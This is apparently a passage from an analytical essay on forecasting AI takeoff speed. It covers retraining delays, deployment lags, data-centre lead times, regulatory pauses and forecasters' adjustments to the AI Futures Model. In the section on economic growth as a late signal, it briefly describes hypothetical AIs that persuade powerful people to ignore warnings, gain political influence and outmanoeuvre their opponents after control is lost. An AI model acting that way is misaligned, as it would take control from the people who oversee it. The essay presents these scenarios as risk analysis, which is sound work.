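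The growth formula for a fixed delay supports the same conclusion. In the 16-month case, software would initially double every 35 days if the amount of AI labour stayed the same. A 100-day delay (gτ ≈ 2) would then leave 43% of the growth rate, and a 30-day delay (gτ ≈ 0.6) would leave 67%. If software progress were ten times slower, a 100-day delay would leave 84%. How much retraining matters therefore depends on whether training times fall before research speeds up or only afterwards.

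Davidson concludes that retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. If training still takes about three months when AI takes over AI research, the explosion is unlikely to finish in less than 10 months. It could be faster if training runs already took a month or less by then. Developers might also find large improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompting or more efficient ways to run a model, but neither analysis includes these.

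A later paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, supports the view that retraining changes the speed of the explosion more than its general character. Their model caps software efficiency at somewhere between a million and 10 quadrillion times its level when AI first automates AI research. They give about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. In a variant of the model, developers use some of the software progress to shorten training. They still find that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as in the recent past and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

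The training time that the AI Futures Project added to its model in August 2026 has a similar effect. The model now simulates the leading AI system's training run, which made takeoff somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters. The change mostly affects very fast takeoffs, as the growth formula would suggest, because AI then improves a lot in the time one training run takes. Simulating the training run also lets the group estimate the effect of a policy that reduces the computing power available to AI developers.

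Halstead suspects the model still leaves out other steps that have to happen one after another, because real AI research has many more interacting stages. Several short delays in one loop can matter together even if none matters alone. If progress has to pass through three stages that each take a month, the relevant delay is three months.

### Does AI progress have to wait for deployment?

A training run takes months, but a new technology can take decades to spread through the economy. If AI progress depends on what developers learn from that spread, this delay could dominate all the others.

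*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, argues that progress in AI depends on its use in the real world. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing their paper with *AI 2027*, describes the process they have in mind. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws slowly change to make full use of them. Each stage needs results from the ones before it, but inventors and product developers also need feedback from real use to make their next advance.

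Narayanan and Kapoor's main example contrasts AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero took only a few hours to learn to play chess better than any human, because it could learn everything it needed by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took decades because engineers had to test them on real roads, use the results to improve them, and then test them in slightly harder conditions. In slides for a talk, Narayanan sums up the claim as "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation" and adds that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing.

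The same problem could arise in many other fields. The health software company Epic developed a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Much of what workers know is a trade secret or exists only in their heads, so developers cannot simply add it to the training data. AI may need experiments on people or institutions to gain new knowledge about medicine or economic policy, and society has good reasons to limit how quickly such experiments expand.

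*AI 2027* describes a feedback loop closer to AlphaZero's, in which AI writes code and runs experiments inside a company's own data centres. Developers can test code in the laboratory, and *Lab vs. Life* also notes an argument that an AI with superhuman coding ability may have general skills that help it learn other work with little feedback. Deployment could also be faster than for earlier technologies, because AI might adapt to existing jobs instead of requiring firms to reorganise them, and because firms or countries that adopt it quickly could outcompete those that wait.

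The disagreement is easier to assess if the loop has two parts. Suppose that a share q of the feedback that drives progress has to wait τ years for deployment, while the rest is available immediately in the laboratory:

x′(t) = g·[(1 − q)·x(t) + q·x(t − τ)].

The steady growth rate then satisfies

λ = g·(1 − q + q·e^(−λτ)).

If AI would grow at 100% a year without any delay, deployment has the following effect:

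| Time needed for deployment | Growth if 20% of feedback needs deployment | If 50% does | If all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 88% | 74% | 57% |
| 5 years | 80% | 53% | 27% |
| 20 years | 80% | 50% | 11% |

Growth cannot fall below (1 − q)·g, however long deployment takes. If half of the feedback comes from the laboratory, growth is almost the same whether deployment takes 5 years or 20. To show that AI capabilities will improve slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need to show both that AI spreads slowly through the economy and that laboratory work is a poor substitute for real use.

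The formula assumes that learning in the laboratory can substitute for real-world experience. If each advance needs both, as with self-driving cars, fast laboratory work soon runs out of things to improve, and further progress has to wait for deployment. The need for real-world experience probably differs between fields. Coding is close to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, while medicine is closer to self-driving cars. A takeoff measured across all cognitive tasks includes both kinds of work.

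METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress had doubled in speed is some evidence that AI research can accelerate without waiting for the rest of the economy. But many people were already using Anthropic's models, so the estimate cannot show how fast the company would have progressed without user feedback. It also concerns AI research, where the case for learning in the laboratory is strongest.

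In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement of their thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that more capable AI affects society only after many further steps, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy it. This weaker claim could be true even if AI improved itself entirely inside a laboratory. Forecasters who accept only the weaker claim should therefore apply a lag to the impact forecast alone, and those who accept the stronger claim should also slow the capabilities forecast.

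The Full Takeoff Model leaves out the time workers need to change jobs. Davidson considers this realistic for a coding assistant that speeds up part of a programmer's job, since the programmer can spend more time on the rest, but unrealistic for AI that replaces a whole occupation. If AI automated trucking, drivers would need time to find and learn other work, and output would be lower in the meantime.

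Davidson expects such delays to matter more for the wider economy than for AI research, where he doesn't expect AI to replace whole jobs one at a time. In his model, most of the acceleration in capabilities comes from faster software and chip research, so he thinks that adding delays for displaced workers would change the capabilities takeoff only a little. They would still affect it indirectly, because lower output leaves less money for larger training runs.

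## Lags that grow or shrink during takeoff

Many frictions change as AI advances. Larger data centres take longer to build, for example, while more capable AI may need less help to fit into a firm. To represent this, let the lag depend on time, so that an event due at time t in the baseline happens at t + τ(t). As noted earlier, takeoff duration changes by the second milestone's lag minus the first's:

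(T₂ + τ(T₂)) − (T₁ + τ(T₁)) = (T₂ − T₁) + (τ(T₂) − τ(T₁)).

To find the effect on speed, write the corrected trajectory as

y(t + τ(t)) = x(t).

Differentiating both sides gives y′·(1 + τ′) = x′, so

y′ = x′ / (1 + τ′).

Here τ′ is the change in the lag per year of baseline progress.

| Change in the lag per baseline year | Speed relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Grows by 12 months | 0.5 |
| Grows by 8 months | 0.6 |
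| None (fixed lag) | 1 |
| Shrinks by 6 months | 2 |
| Shrinks by 10 months | 6 |

A lag that grows by 8 months per baseline year is equivalent to rate scaling at 0.6, because 12 months of baseline progress then take 20 months. Each calendar year contains 0.6 years of baseline progress, so the lag grows by about 5 months per calendar year, as stated earlier.

### Longer waits for larger projects

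In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in an AI company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a new AI system and deploying it. Small projects can rent chips within days, but the largest need new power plants and chip factories.

| Main constraint | Company's investment in computing power | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
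| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investment grows ten-thousandfold from the top of the table to the bottom, and the lead time rises by four to five years. Many of the estimates are rough. For example, the estimate for a new chip factory combines about three years of construction with an allowance for permits and other preparation, and US environmental reviews alone averaged around 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018.

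Epoch AI expects investors to expand in smaller steps rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are very uncertain and an overestimate at that scale would be extremely expensive. They would pay for one expansion, see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next. This makes long lead times matter more, because investors would have to wait through one at each step before getting that information.

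According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the company would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

Suppose the lead time grows by one year with each tenfold increase. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, so the lead time grows by 1.8 years. Adding this once to the 2030 date gives about 2032, which does not by itself explain a delay of five years. A lag that grows this way would also amount to ordinary rate scaling. With growth of 2.2 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years, so a lag that grows by one year over that period slows progress to 1/(1 + 1/2.9), or about 74% of the baseline speed.

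According to Epoch AI, the longer lead times "accumulate" into a larger total delay. Epoch gives no formula, but a simple calculation comes close to its result. Suppose OpenAI expands in rounds that each multiply its computing power by 2.2, and that a round took one year in 2025. If each round has to finish before the next one starts, every later round is held up by all the earlier delays as well as its own.

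| Round | Computing power at the end | Extra lead time at that size | Total delay if rounds follow one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 billion | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 2 | $73 billion | 0.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 3 | $160 billion | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 4 | $350 billion | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 5 | $770 billion | 1.7 years | 5.1 years |

After five rounds, the company has a little less than a trillion dollars' worth of computing power and is about five years behind the trend. No single value of k describes this path, because the first round runs at 75% of the baseline speed and the fifth at 37%.

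If the company starts each round before the last one finishes, the waits overlap and the delay is only the extra lead time in the third column. The forecast therefore depends on how long construction takes and how far investors insist on seeing results before the next round starts. Companies overlap their projects to some extent. Meta's Hyperion data centre is planned to become one of the largest in the world by 2028. Epoch AI's timeline for it starts in December 2024, ten months before chips were running at Prometheus, the company's earlier giant site.

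The size of the increase is also uncertain. Near the end of its post, Epoch AI puts it at 8 months per tenfold step instead of a year, and considers 4 months plausible. In the calculation above, using 8 months would cut the total delay after five rounds from 5.1 years to 3.4, and using 4 months would cut it to 1.7.

Epoch AI gives several reasons why lead times might slow AI less than it expects. With better benchmarks, investors could learn what a system will earn before anyone deploys it. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money to build, and enough spending can shorten construction. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Robots and AI-designed projects might eventually shorten lead times further. But the estimate leaves out some possible bottlenecks, such as the time needed to train construction and factory workers.

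Slower growth in total computing power would also take time to affect the largest training runs. Epoch AI thought companies could keep increasing the computing power used in these runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by devoting a larger share of their chips to training.

### Has computing power slowed down?

So far, the leading companies' spending growth has sped up. Epoch AI based its growth rate of 2.2 times a year on OpenAI's spending on computing power, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. OpenAI then planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's spending growth at 3 times a year and Anthropic's at 4 times. The lead-time calculation above would have predicted growth of about 1.8 times a year in the first round.

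Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that construction has also been quick, with the largest sites going from empty land to operation in under two years, compared with two to three years in the table. It also reports an August 2026 analysis finding that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth, so investors' caution has not yet had the effect that the lead-time argument predicts.

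The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing power faster than the world does because they started with a small share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they used 15–20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Continuing to quadruple every year would then require AI investment, already close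 to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

This suggests that the lag may start to grow later than Epoch AI first estimated. The longest lead times in its table are for new chip factories, and a company doesn't have to wait for those while it can take over existing chips from other users. A forecaster who accepts this argument could start the slowdown in the late 2020s instead of 2025. Growth would still slow rather than hit a ceiling, because even constant spending adds new chips every year and the chips keep improving.

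### When adoption lags shrink

If lags shrink during takeoff, the impact takeoff can be faster than the capabilities takeoff. In the earlier example, AI can do 20% of tasks in year 3 and 100% in year 6. Suppose firms take 5 years to adopt the AI that can do 20% of tasks, but only 2.5 years to adopt the AI that can do all of them. They then reach the two milestones in years 8 and 8.5. The impact takeoff lasts 6 months, compared with 3 years for the capabilities takeoff, even though the lags delay both milestones.

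The lag cannot shrink by more than a year per baseline year. If firms needed only 1.5 years to adopt the more capable AI, the formula would put full automation in year 7.5, before the 20% milestone in year 8. But AI that does every task also does the first 20%, so firms would in effect skip the weaker systems and reach both milestones in year 7.5.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also describes the opposite case, in which capabilities rise quickly but regulation and safety concerns hold back their use, and society removes these obstacles over many decades.

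A shrinking lag changes the ratio between successive doubling times of world output, while a fixed lag does not. In the earlier example, output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2. If the lag falls from 5 years to 3.5 during the last doubling, that doubling takes 6 months instead of 2 years, and the ratio between the last two doubling times rises from 4 to 16. Davidson calculates that no ratio in the past thousand years has been above 3, but estimates a more than 20% chance that AI will produce a ratio above 8.

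### Economic growth as a late signal

If adoption lags are long, economic growth says little about how capable AI already is. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI capable of speeding up growth and AI capable of causing a point of no return may appear at different times, and each will take some time to have its effect. Growth accelerates first only if

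A + a < B + b,

where A and B are the dates on which the two kinds of AI appear, and a and b are the lags before their effects. If AI that can raise growth appears in year 3 and takes 5 years to spread, growth accelerates in year 8. If AI that can take power appears in year 6 and needs one year, the point of no return comes in year 7.

Kokotajlo thinks the lag before a point of no return could well be shorter than the lag before the world economy accelerates. To accelerate the economy, companies have to design and test many new products, build factories and compete with established firms. AI also has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to gain political influence, and an AI might only need to persuade powerful people to keep ignoring warnings about it.

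In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, technologies that could raise economic growth take years to spread. By the time they do, AI research has accelerated so much that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. Economic growth figures would give almost no warning of this jump, but society would still have years of warning from research trends and profitable early products, which everyone can see.

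In a scenario with the opposite pattern, a government gathers most of the country's computing power and quickly builds a human-level AI, which soon outmanoeuvres its opponents. But the AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it takes years to transform the economy, and growth accelerates gradually after control has already been lost.

Kokotajlo notes as a historical precedent that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while world economic growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison. In a reply to the post, Matthew Barnett adds that output can fall at first when a major new technology arrives, because firms have to pay for reorganisation before they benefit.

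Kokotajlo later recounted that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products. Companies could then deploy each system and profit from it in the months or years before a much better one appeared.

### Would regulation hide AI's progress?

The main question is whether adoption lags shrink gradually or stay long until the end. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this online. Christiano argued that existing AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast to deploy, so there must be AI in between that takes an intermediate time.

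Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, replied that most of the lag comes from regulation and bureaucracy, which moderately better technology does not remove. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would save almost no time. Perfect machine translation would not open borders. Governments would make it as hard for AI to build houses as they already make it for people. Yudkowsky suggested that a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car by the time its AI ends the world, but that regulators would normally have taken a few more years to approve the car.

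In this view, the lag stays at several years for most of the economy until AI is powerful enough to bypass institutions altogether, then falls to zero at once. World output grows at its usual rate until shortly before the end, and economic forecasts give no warning.

Christiano thought this was unlikely across the whole world. Some governments might refuse to let anyone build, but others would allow it, and there is a lot to build, including factories, solar panels, robots, power lines and the contents of data centres. He expected investment in AI to grow rapidly and thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, though perhaps too late to be a useful warning. Yudkowsky answered that regulators in different countries tend to make the same mistakes, and gave the example of the whole developed world rejecting open borders.

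The two positions are hard to test in advance because they overlap for most of the period before a takeoff. Yudkowsky also expected AI to make money where regulation is light, such as in coding tools and chatbots. Coding tools have since driven much of the growth in AI companies' revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. AI investment of nearly $1 trillion a year fits Christiano's forecast of a spending boom better than Yudkowsky's expectation that bureaucracy would limit AI's profits and therefore investment. But the world economy has not come close to growing 10% in a year, and success in coding is weak evidence of how quickly AI will spread in housing or medicine.

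A forecaster can use different lags for different parts of the economy. The lag could be a few months and shrinking for software, and many years and nearly constant for building permits. The takeoff in total output would then begin with the industries that adopt AI quickly, and its speed would depend on how much of the economy they make up and how much they rely on the rest.

### Pauses and catch-up

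A temporary ceiling can create a lag that later shrinks. Suppose a law freezes the use of AI from date a to date b, while laboratories keep improving it. If firms can adopt everything they missed as soon as the law ends, an event due at time t during the freeze happens at b, so

τ(t) = b − t.

The lag falls by one year per baseline year, which is the fastest it can fall. All the delayed events therefore happen at the same time, b, and events due after b happen on time.

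In the exponential-growth version of the example, AI can do 20% of tasks in year 3, 50% in year 4.7 and 100% in year 6. With a freeze from year 4 to year 6 and immediate catch-up, firms still automate 20% of tasks in year 3, but reach both 50% and 100% in year 6. The freeze does not change the dates of the first and last milestones, so a forecaster who looked only at those would miss the jump between them.

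A pause in AI development works similarly if it restricts only some of the inputs. Suppose that larger training runs and better algorithms normally contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, and that a government caps the size of training runs for two years. The outcome depends on what companies do during those two years.

| During the two-year cap | Lag when the cap ends | Lag after developers use their stockpile |
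|---|---|---|
| Companies keep adding chips and improving algorithms | 1 year | 0 |
| Companies stop adding chips but keep improving algorithms | 1 year | 1 year |
| Companies keep adding chips but stop improving algorithms | 2 years | 1 year |
| Companies stop doing both | 2 years | 2 years |

In the first case, the cap causes no lasting delay beyond the few months needed for a new training run. Developers then make two years of progress in training run size in a single step.

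Catch-up can happen without a stockpile, because in the software equation introduced earlier, easy ideas remain available if nobody looks for them. Suppose all software research stops for two years, while the chips and trained researchers available for it keep doubling annually, and λ is 1. When research restarts, it has four times the inputs and the same problems as when it stopped. Software is 2 years behind the baseline when the pause ends, about 8 months behind a year later, and less than 4 months behind a year after that.

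If AI supplies the research inputs, progress depends only on AI's own level, which the pause leaves unchanged, so there is no such catch-up. Research resumes where it stopped and stays two years behind permanently. A pause early in AI development, when people and purchased chips provide most of the inputs, may therefore delay superintelligence by less than an equally long pause after AI has taken over the research.

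Inputs are more likely to keep accumulating if people expect the pause to end. A company that expects to train larger systems next year has a reason to keep buying chips. If it expects a permanent ban, it may cancel its orders, and the long lead times in Epoch AI's table would delay its recovery. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next expansion would also have to wait longer if the pause kept products off the market.

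If a restriction applied only to the leading companies, others would have more room to catch up, because they would keep adding chips. According to Epoch AI, the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Companies can also gain access to existing chips quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

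Companies catch up more slowly when progress depends on steps they cannot do in advance or skip. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, cannot make up two years of missed road tests by buying more computers. Firms may also need time to reorganise before they can use AI that improved while a law barred them from using it.

Christiano generally expects a gradual takeoff, but he considers a sudden one very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. By then, AI could already be good enough to make research much faster as soon as they start using it.

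Such a jump could be dangerous even if it came later than the baseline takeoff. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that developers will probably need each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. If they use two years of accumulated chips in a single training run, they skip the generations in between. They could avoid this by lifting the cap in stages, which would limit how fast AI catches up.

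## Correcting dates and durations separately

A lag that shrinks during takeoff makes the takeoff start later and finish faster. A forecaster who adjusts a model's output by judgment can get the same result more directly, by correcting the start date and the duration one at a time:

T₁′ = T₁ + τ

T₂′ = T₁′ + D/m.

Here D is the baseline takeoff duration, τ delays the start, and a value of m above 1 speeds up the takeoff itself. The AI Futures Project has published several adjustments of this kind, with its reasons.

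### A later start and a faster takeoff

In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameters gave a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder. Lifland set his own median later, at mid-2032. According to the AI Futures Project, his main reason was that the model probably contained undiscovered mistakes. The group's previous model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland had pushed his own forecast back to 2030 for the same reason, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller allowance this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of training data could cause a delay, since the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms.

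For the takeoff that follows, from the automated coder to superintelligence, Lifland adjusted in the other direction.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years | 57% | 40% |

Lifland thought that undiscovered mistakes would, on average, make takeoff slower too, but that two omitted factors that would speed it up mattered more. One is that AI could automate chip research, chip production and much of the rest of the economy. This takes longer to have an effect than software research, but it might make a substantial difference within a year. The other is that a company with a vast supply of AI researchers could shift to research that needs more thinking and fewer experiments.

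Automated chip production mainly shortens the slow takeoffs. The model's fastest takeoffs usually depend on AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In 38% of simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come sooner than the last. In the median simulation, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. Some of these takeoffs stall until the company gets more computing power, which AI-run factories could supply.

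No single lag or rate factor reproduces Lifland's two adjustments. Moving the median for the automated coder from 5 years away to 6.5 requires either a lag of 1.5 years or a rate factor k of about 0.77. The lag would leave the chance of a takeoff within three years at 43%. The rate factor would lower that chance, because only takeoffs that last less than 2.3 years in the baseline would then finish within three years. A k above 1 would raise the chance of a fast takeoff, but it would also make the automated coder arrive earlier.

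Even a separate speed factor m for the takeoff doesn't quite reproduce Lifland's forecast. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the model's two published probabilities reaches 30% at about 1.3 years and 60% at about 9 years. Lifland's forecast reaches the same probabilities at 1 and 3 years, so m would have to be about 1.3 for short takeoffs and about 3 for long ones.

The dates have the same problem. Lifland also moved the 90th percentile for the automated coder from 2062 to 2085. The lag that fits the shift in the median would put it in 2063, and the rate factor would put it around 2073.

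Kokotajlo kept the model's median date but widened the range on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of a dramatic acceleration by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no artificial general intelligence by 2050. He felt intuitively that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, but he also wanted to be cautious. Like Lifland, he shifted some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He trusted the model less on takeoff speeds than on dates, because few people have studied what happens after AI takes over AI research.

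The shift to later dates looks less justified now that Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo's wider range at least gave more weight to an early acceleration.

### Why the gap between median dates is misleading

Forecasters often publish a median date for each milestone. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland warned against subtracting one of these dates from another to get the takeoff duration. His median dates were about 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was about 1.25 years.

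The difference arises because both the start date and the duration have a long tail of high values. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to come in 2, 6 or 20 years, and takeoff is equally likely to last 6 months, 1 year or 10 years, whatever the start date. The nine possible dates for the second milestone are

2.5, 3, 6.5, 7, 12, 16, 20.5, 21 and 30 years from now.

The median time to the first milestone is 6 years, and the median time to the later one is 12 years. These medians are 6 years apart, although the median takeoff lasts 1 year.

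A forecaster who delays only the second median by two years has therefore not said whether takeoff became longer. To track both dates and durations, the forecaster has to correct each simulated future as a whole and then calculate the medians. The long tail also matters. Lifland's median for the time from the automated coder to superintelligence was two years, but he gave about a one in five chance of it taking ten years or more.

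### A maximum and a minimum length

According to the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecasts with the group in August 2026, corrected the simulated futures directly. Each simulation has a date for the automated coder and a later date for TED-AI. Halstead kept the first date and adjusted the time between the two.

For each simulation, he drew a maximum takeoff length at random, with equal chances of no limit, ten years, five years and two years. If the simulated takeoff was longer than the maximum, he shortened it to the maximum. He also applied a minimum length of six months to each simulation with 25% probability. In symbols, the corrected duration is

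D′ = max(min(D, M), F),

where M is the maximum and F is the minimum, which is zero in three quarters of cases. The order of the two steps makes no difference, because even the shortest maximum is longer than six months.

| Simulated takeoff | After the correction | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months (75%) or 6 months (25%) | 3 months |
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 years | 4 years (75%) or 2 years (25%) | 3.5 years |
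| 8 years | 8 years (50%), 5 years (25%) or 2 years (25%) | 5.75 years |
| 30 years | 30, 10, 5 or 2 years (25% each) | 11.75 years |

The maximum accounts for two accelerating factors that the model omits, AI's work on chip research and any unprecedented speedup in the production of computing power. Halstead thinks that including them would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. His rule halves the probability of such takeoffs, since two of the four possible limits would cut them short. Whether that makes them "quite unlikely" depends on how common they were in the model. The maximum also overrides ceilings, so a simulation in which AI never reaches TED-AI gets an arrival date in three quarters of cases.

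The minimum represents a friction, the additional sequential research steps that Halstead suspects the model leaves out. He expects these steps to matter mostly in very short takeoffs, which agrees with the formula for a delay inside a feedback loop. But a minimum is a cruder correction, because it lengthens a 2-month takeoff to 6 months and leaves a 7-month takeoff unchanged, although the same steps would presumably slow that one too.

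Halstead's maximum has an effect close to that of one of Lifland's adjustments. In Lifland's December figures, 57% of simulated takeoffs last more than three years. If Halstead's two-year limit applies to a quarter of those, 43% of all takeoffs still last more than three years, and the chance of a takeoff within three years rises from 43% to 57%. Lifland's own adjusted figure was 60%. The chance of a takeoff within one year would stay at 26%, because none of Halstead's limits is that short, whereas Lifland raised it to 30%. The comparison is rough because Lifland's takeoff ends at superintelligence and Halstead's ends at TED-AI.

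### Reweighting simulated futures

Halstead also thought the model's forecast of when the automated coder would arrive was too confident. He lowered the chance of it arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He saw some reasons to expect it earlier, since he thought companies would spend more on computing power than the model assumed, and early results suggested that AI was already good at choosing experiments. But untrustworthy AI or poor judgment could become a bottleneck for coding, and he thought that unknown problems should move the median later.

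He made this correction by changing how much each simulation counts, without changing the dates in any of them. Taking "nearly 90%" as 90%, the weights work out roughly as follows:

| Automated coder arrives | Share in the model | Halstead's share | Weight of each simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 2035 or later | 10% | 20% | 2 |

Reweighting meant to correct only the start date can also change the forecast for takeoff duration. Suppose takeoff lasts less than two years in 60% of the simulations in the top row, 40% of those in the middle row and 20% of those in the bottom row. Reweighting then lowers the overall chance of such a takeoff from 52% to 48%. A fixed lag would have delayed the automated coder without changing this chance.

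The group's November filtering was a more drastic version, since it gave a weight of zero to every simulation that didn't fit METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that in the remaining simulations, the median date for AI to take over AI research is February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also match a smaller speedup in May 2026, because matching it requires slower growth than most of the remaining simulations have. Even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most aggressive in August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup as large as METR's estimate by November, so the filtered result depends on a small and unusual group of simulations.

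### Do later takeoffs run slower?

How much an early or late start changes the expected duration depends on what is uncertain. In the running example, AI can do 20% of tasks in year 3 and 100% in year 6. Suppose a forecaster does not know how strong the frictions are. With rate scaling, the forecaster considers k equally likely to be 1 or 0.5. With a lag, the forecaster considers delays of 0 and 3 years equally likely.

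| Uncertain correction | Early case | Late case | Takeoff duration in the late case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: k is 1 or 0.5 | years 3 and 6 | years 6 and 12 | 6 years |
| Lag: 0 or 3 years | years 3 and 6 | years 6 and 9 | 3 years |
| Lag of 0 or 3 years, with waiting halving the takeoff | years 3 and 6 | years 6 and 7.5 | 1.5 years |

All three forecasts give the same odds for the 20% milestone. But if AI has not reached it by year 4, one forecast puts full automation in year 12, another in year 9 and the third in year 7.5.

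The difference remains when the baseline itself is uncertain. Let A be the baseline time from the anchor date to the first milestone. The covariance of A and D measures how far they tend to be high or low together. If they are unrelated in the baseline and k is independent of both, rate scaling gives them a covariance of

Cov(A/k, D/k) = Var(1/k) × E[A] × E[D],

where Var is the variance and E the average. This is always positive if k is uncertain, because a low k lengthens both. An independent random lag leaves the covariance unchanged:

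Cov(A + τ, D) = Cov(A, D).

The lag does spread out the start dates, so if late arrival and long takeoff were correlated in the baseline, the correlation becomes weaker.

In the AI Futures Model, early coding automation is linked to fast takeoff partly because some assumptions affect both. The group also built in a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. Because the link partly reflects the group's assumptions, it is weak evidence that early automation and fast takeoff go together in the real world.

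Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has written widely on AI forecasting, also thinks a slower takeoff would probably start later. To make fast and slow takeoffs easier to compare, though, her Planned Obsolescence post *Not all short timelines are created equal* starts both in 2028, when AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists. On the fast view, AI improves its own software within months and soon produces technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI can speed up its own progress this much only after it has automated the physical work of making chips and machines, so the change takes years.

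Kokotajlo's doubts point to the last row of the table. If the start came late, companies would have more computing power by then, and he adds that the first methods to reach the threshold would probably use it inefficiently. If so, AI could make large gains by finding better methods for the same chips.

Both arguments could be right about different causes of delay. If AI is late because it contributes little to research, the same weakness should slow the takeoff. If it is late because one idea is missing while data centres keep growing, finding that idea could start a very fast takeoff. A forecaster who is unsure of the cause could run some simulations with each one, instead of applying one correlation to all of them.

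The choice also determines how a forecaster should update on early progress. When the group filtered its simulations in November, evidence that AI was speeding up research made the later stages of takeoff look faster too. Tadepalli rejects this inference because the evidence covers only AI research. On that view, the forecaster should move up the date when AI takes over AI research but not change the estimated time from then to TED-AI.

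### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Until August 2026, it was unclear whether the AI Futures Project's dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The supplementary materials implied that they did, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group then decided to make all its forecasts conditional on AI development going "as fast as is technically feasible", which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

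The condition in the November update is "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which seems slightly different from the August condition. A financial crisis that cut investment in data centres would break the August condition if taken literally, but would not be a deliberate slowdown.

The condition applies to all of these August dates for the automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues published:

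| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A reader who wants an unconditional date has to add the chance of a slowdown and its likely effect. If p is the probability of a slowdown, the chance that AI reaches a milestone by date t is

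(1 − p)·F(t) + p·G(t),

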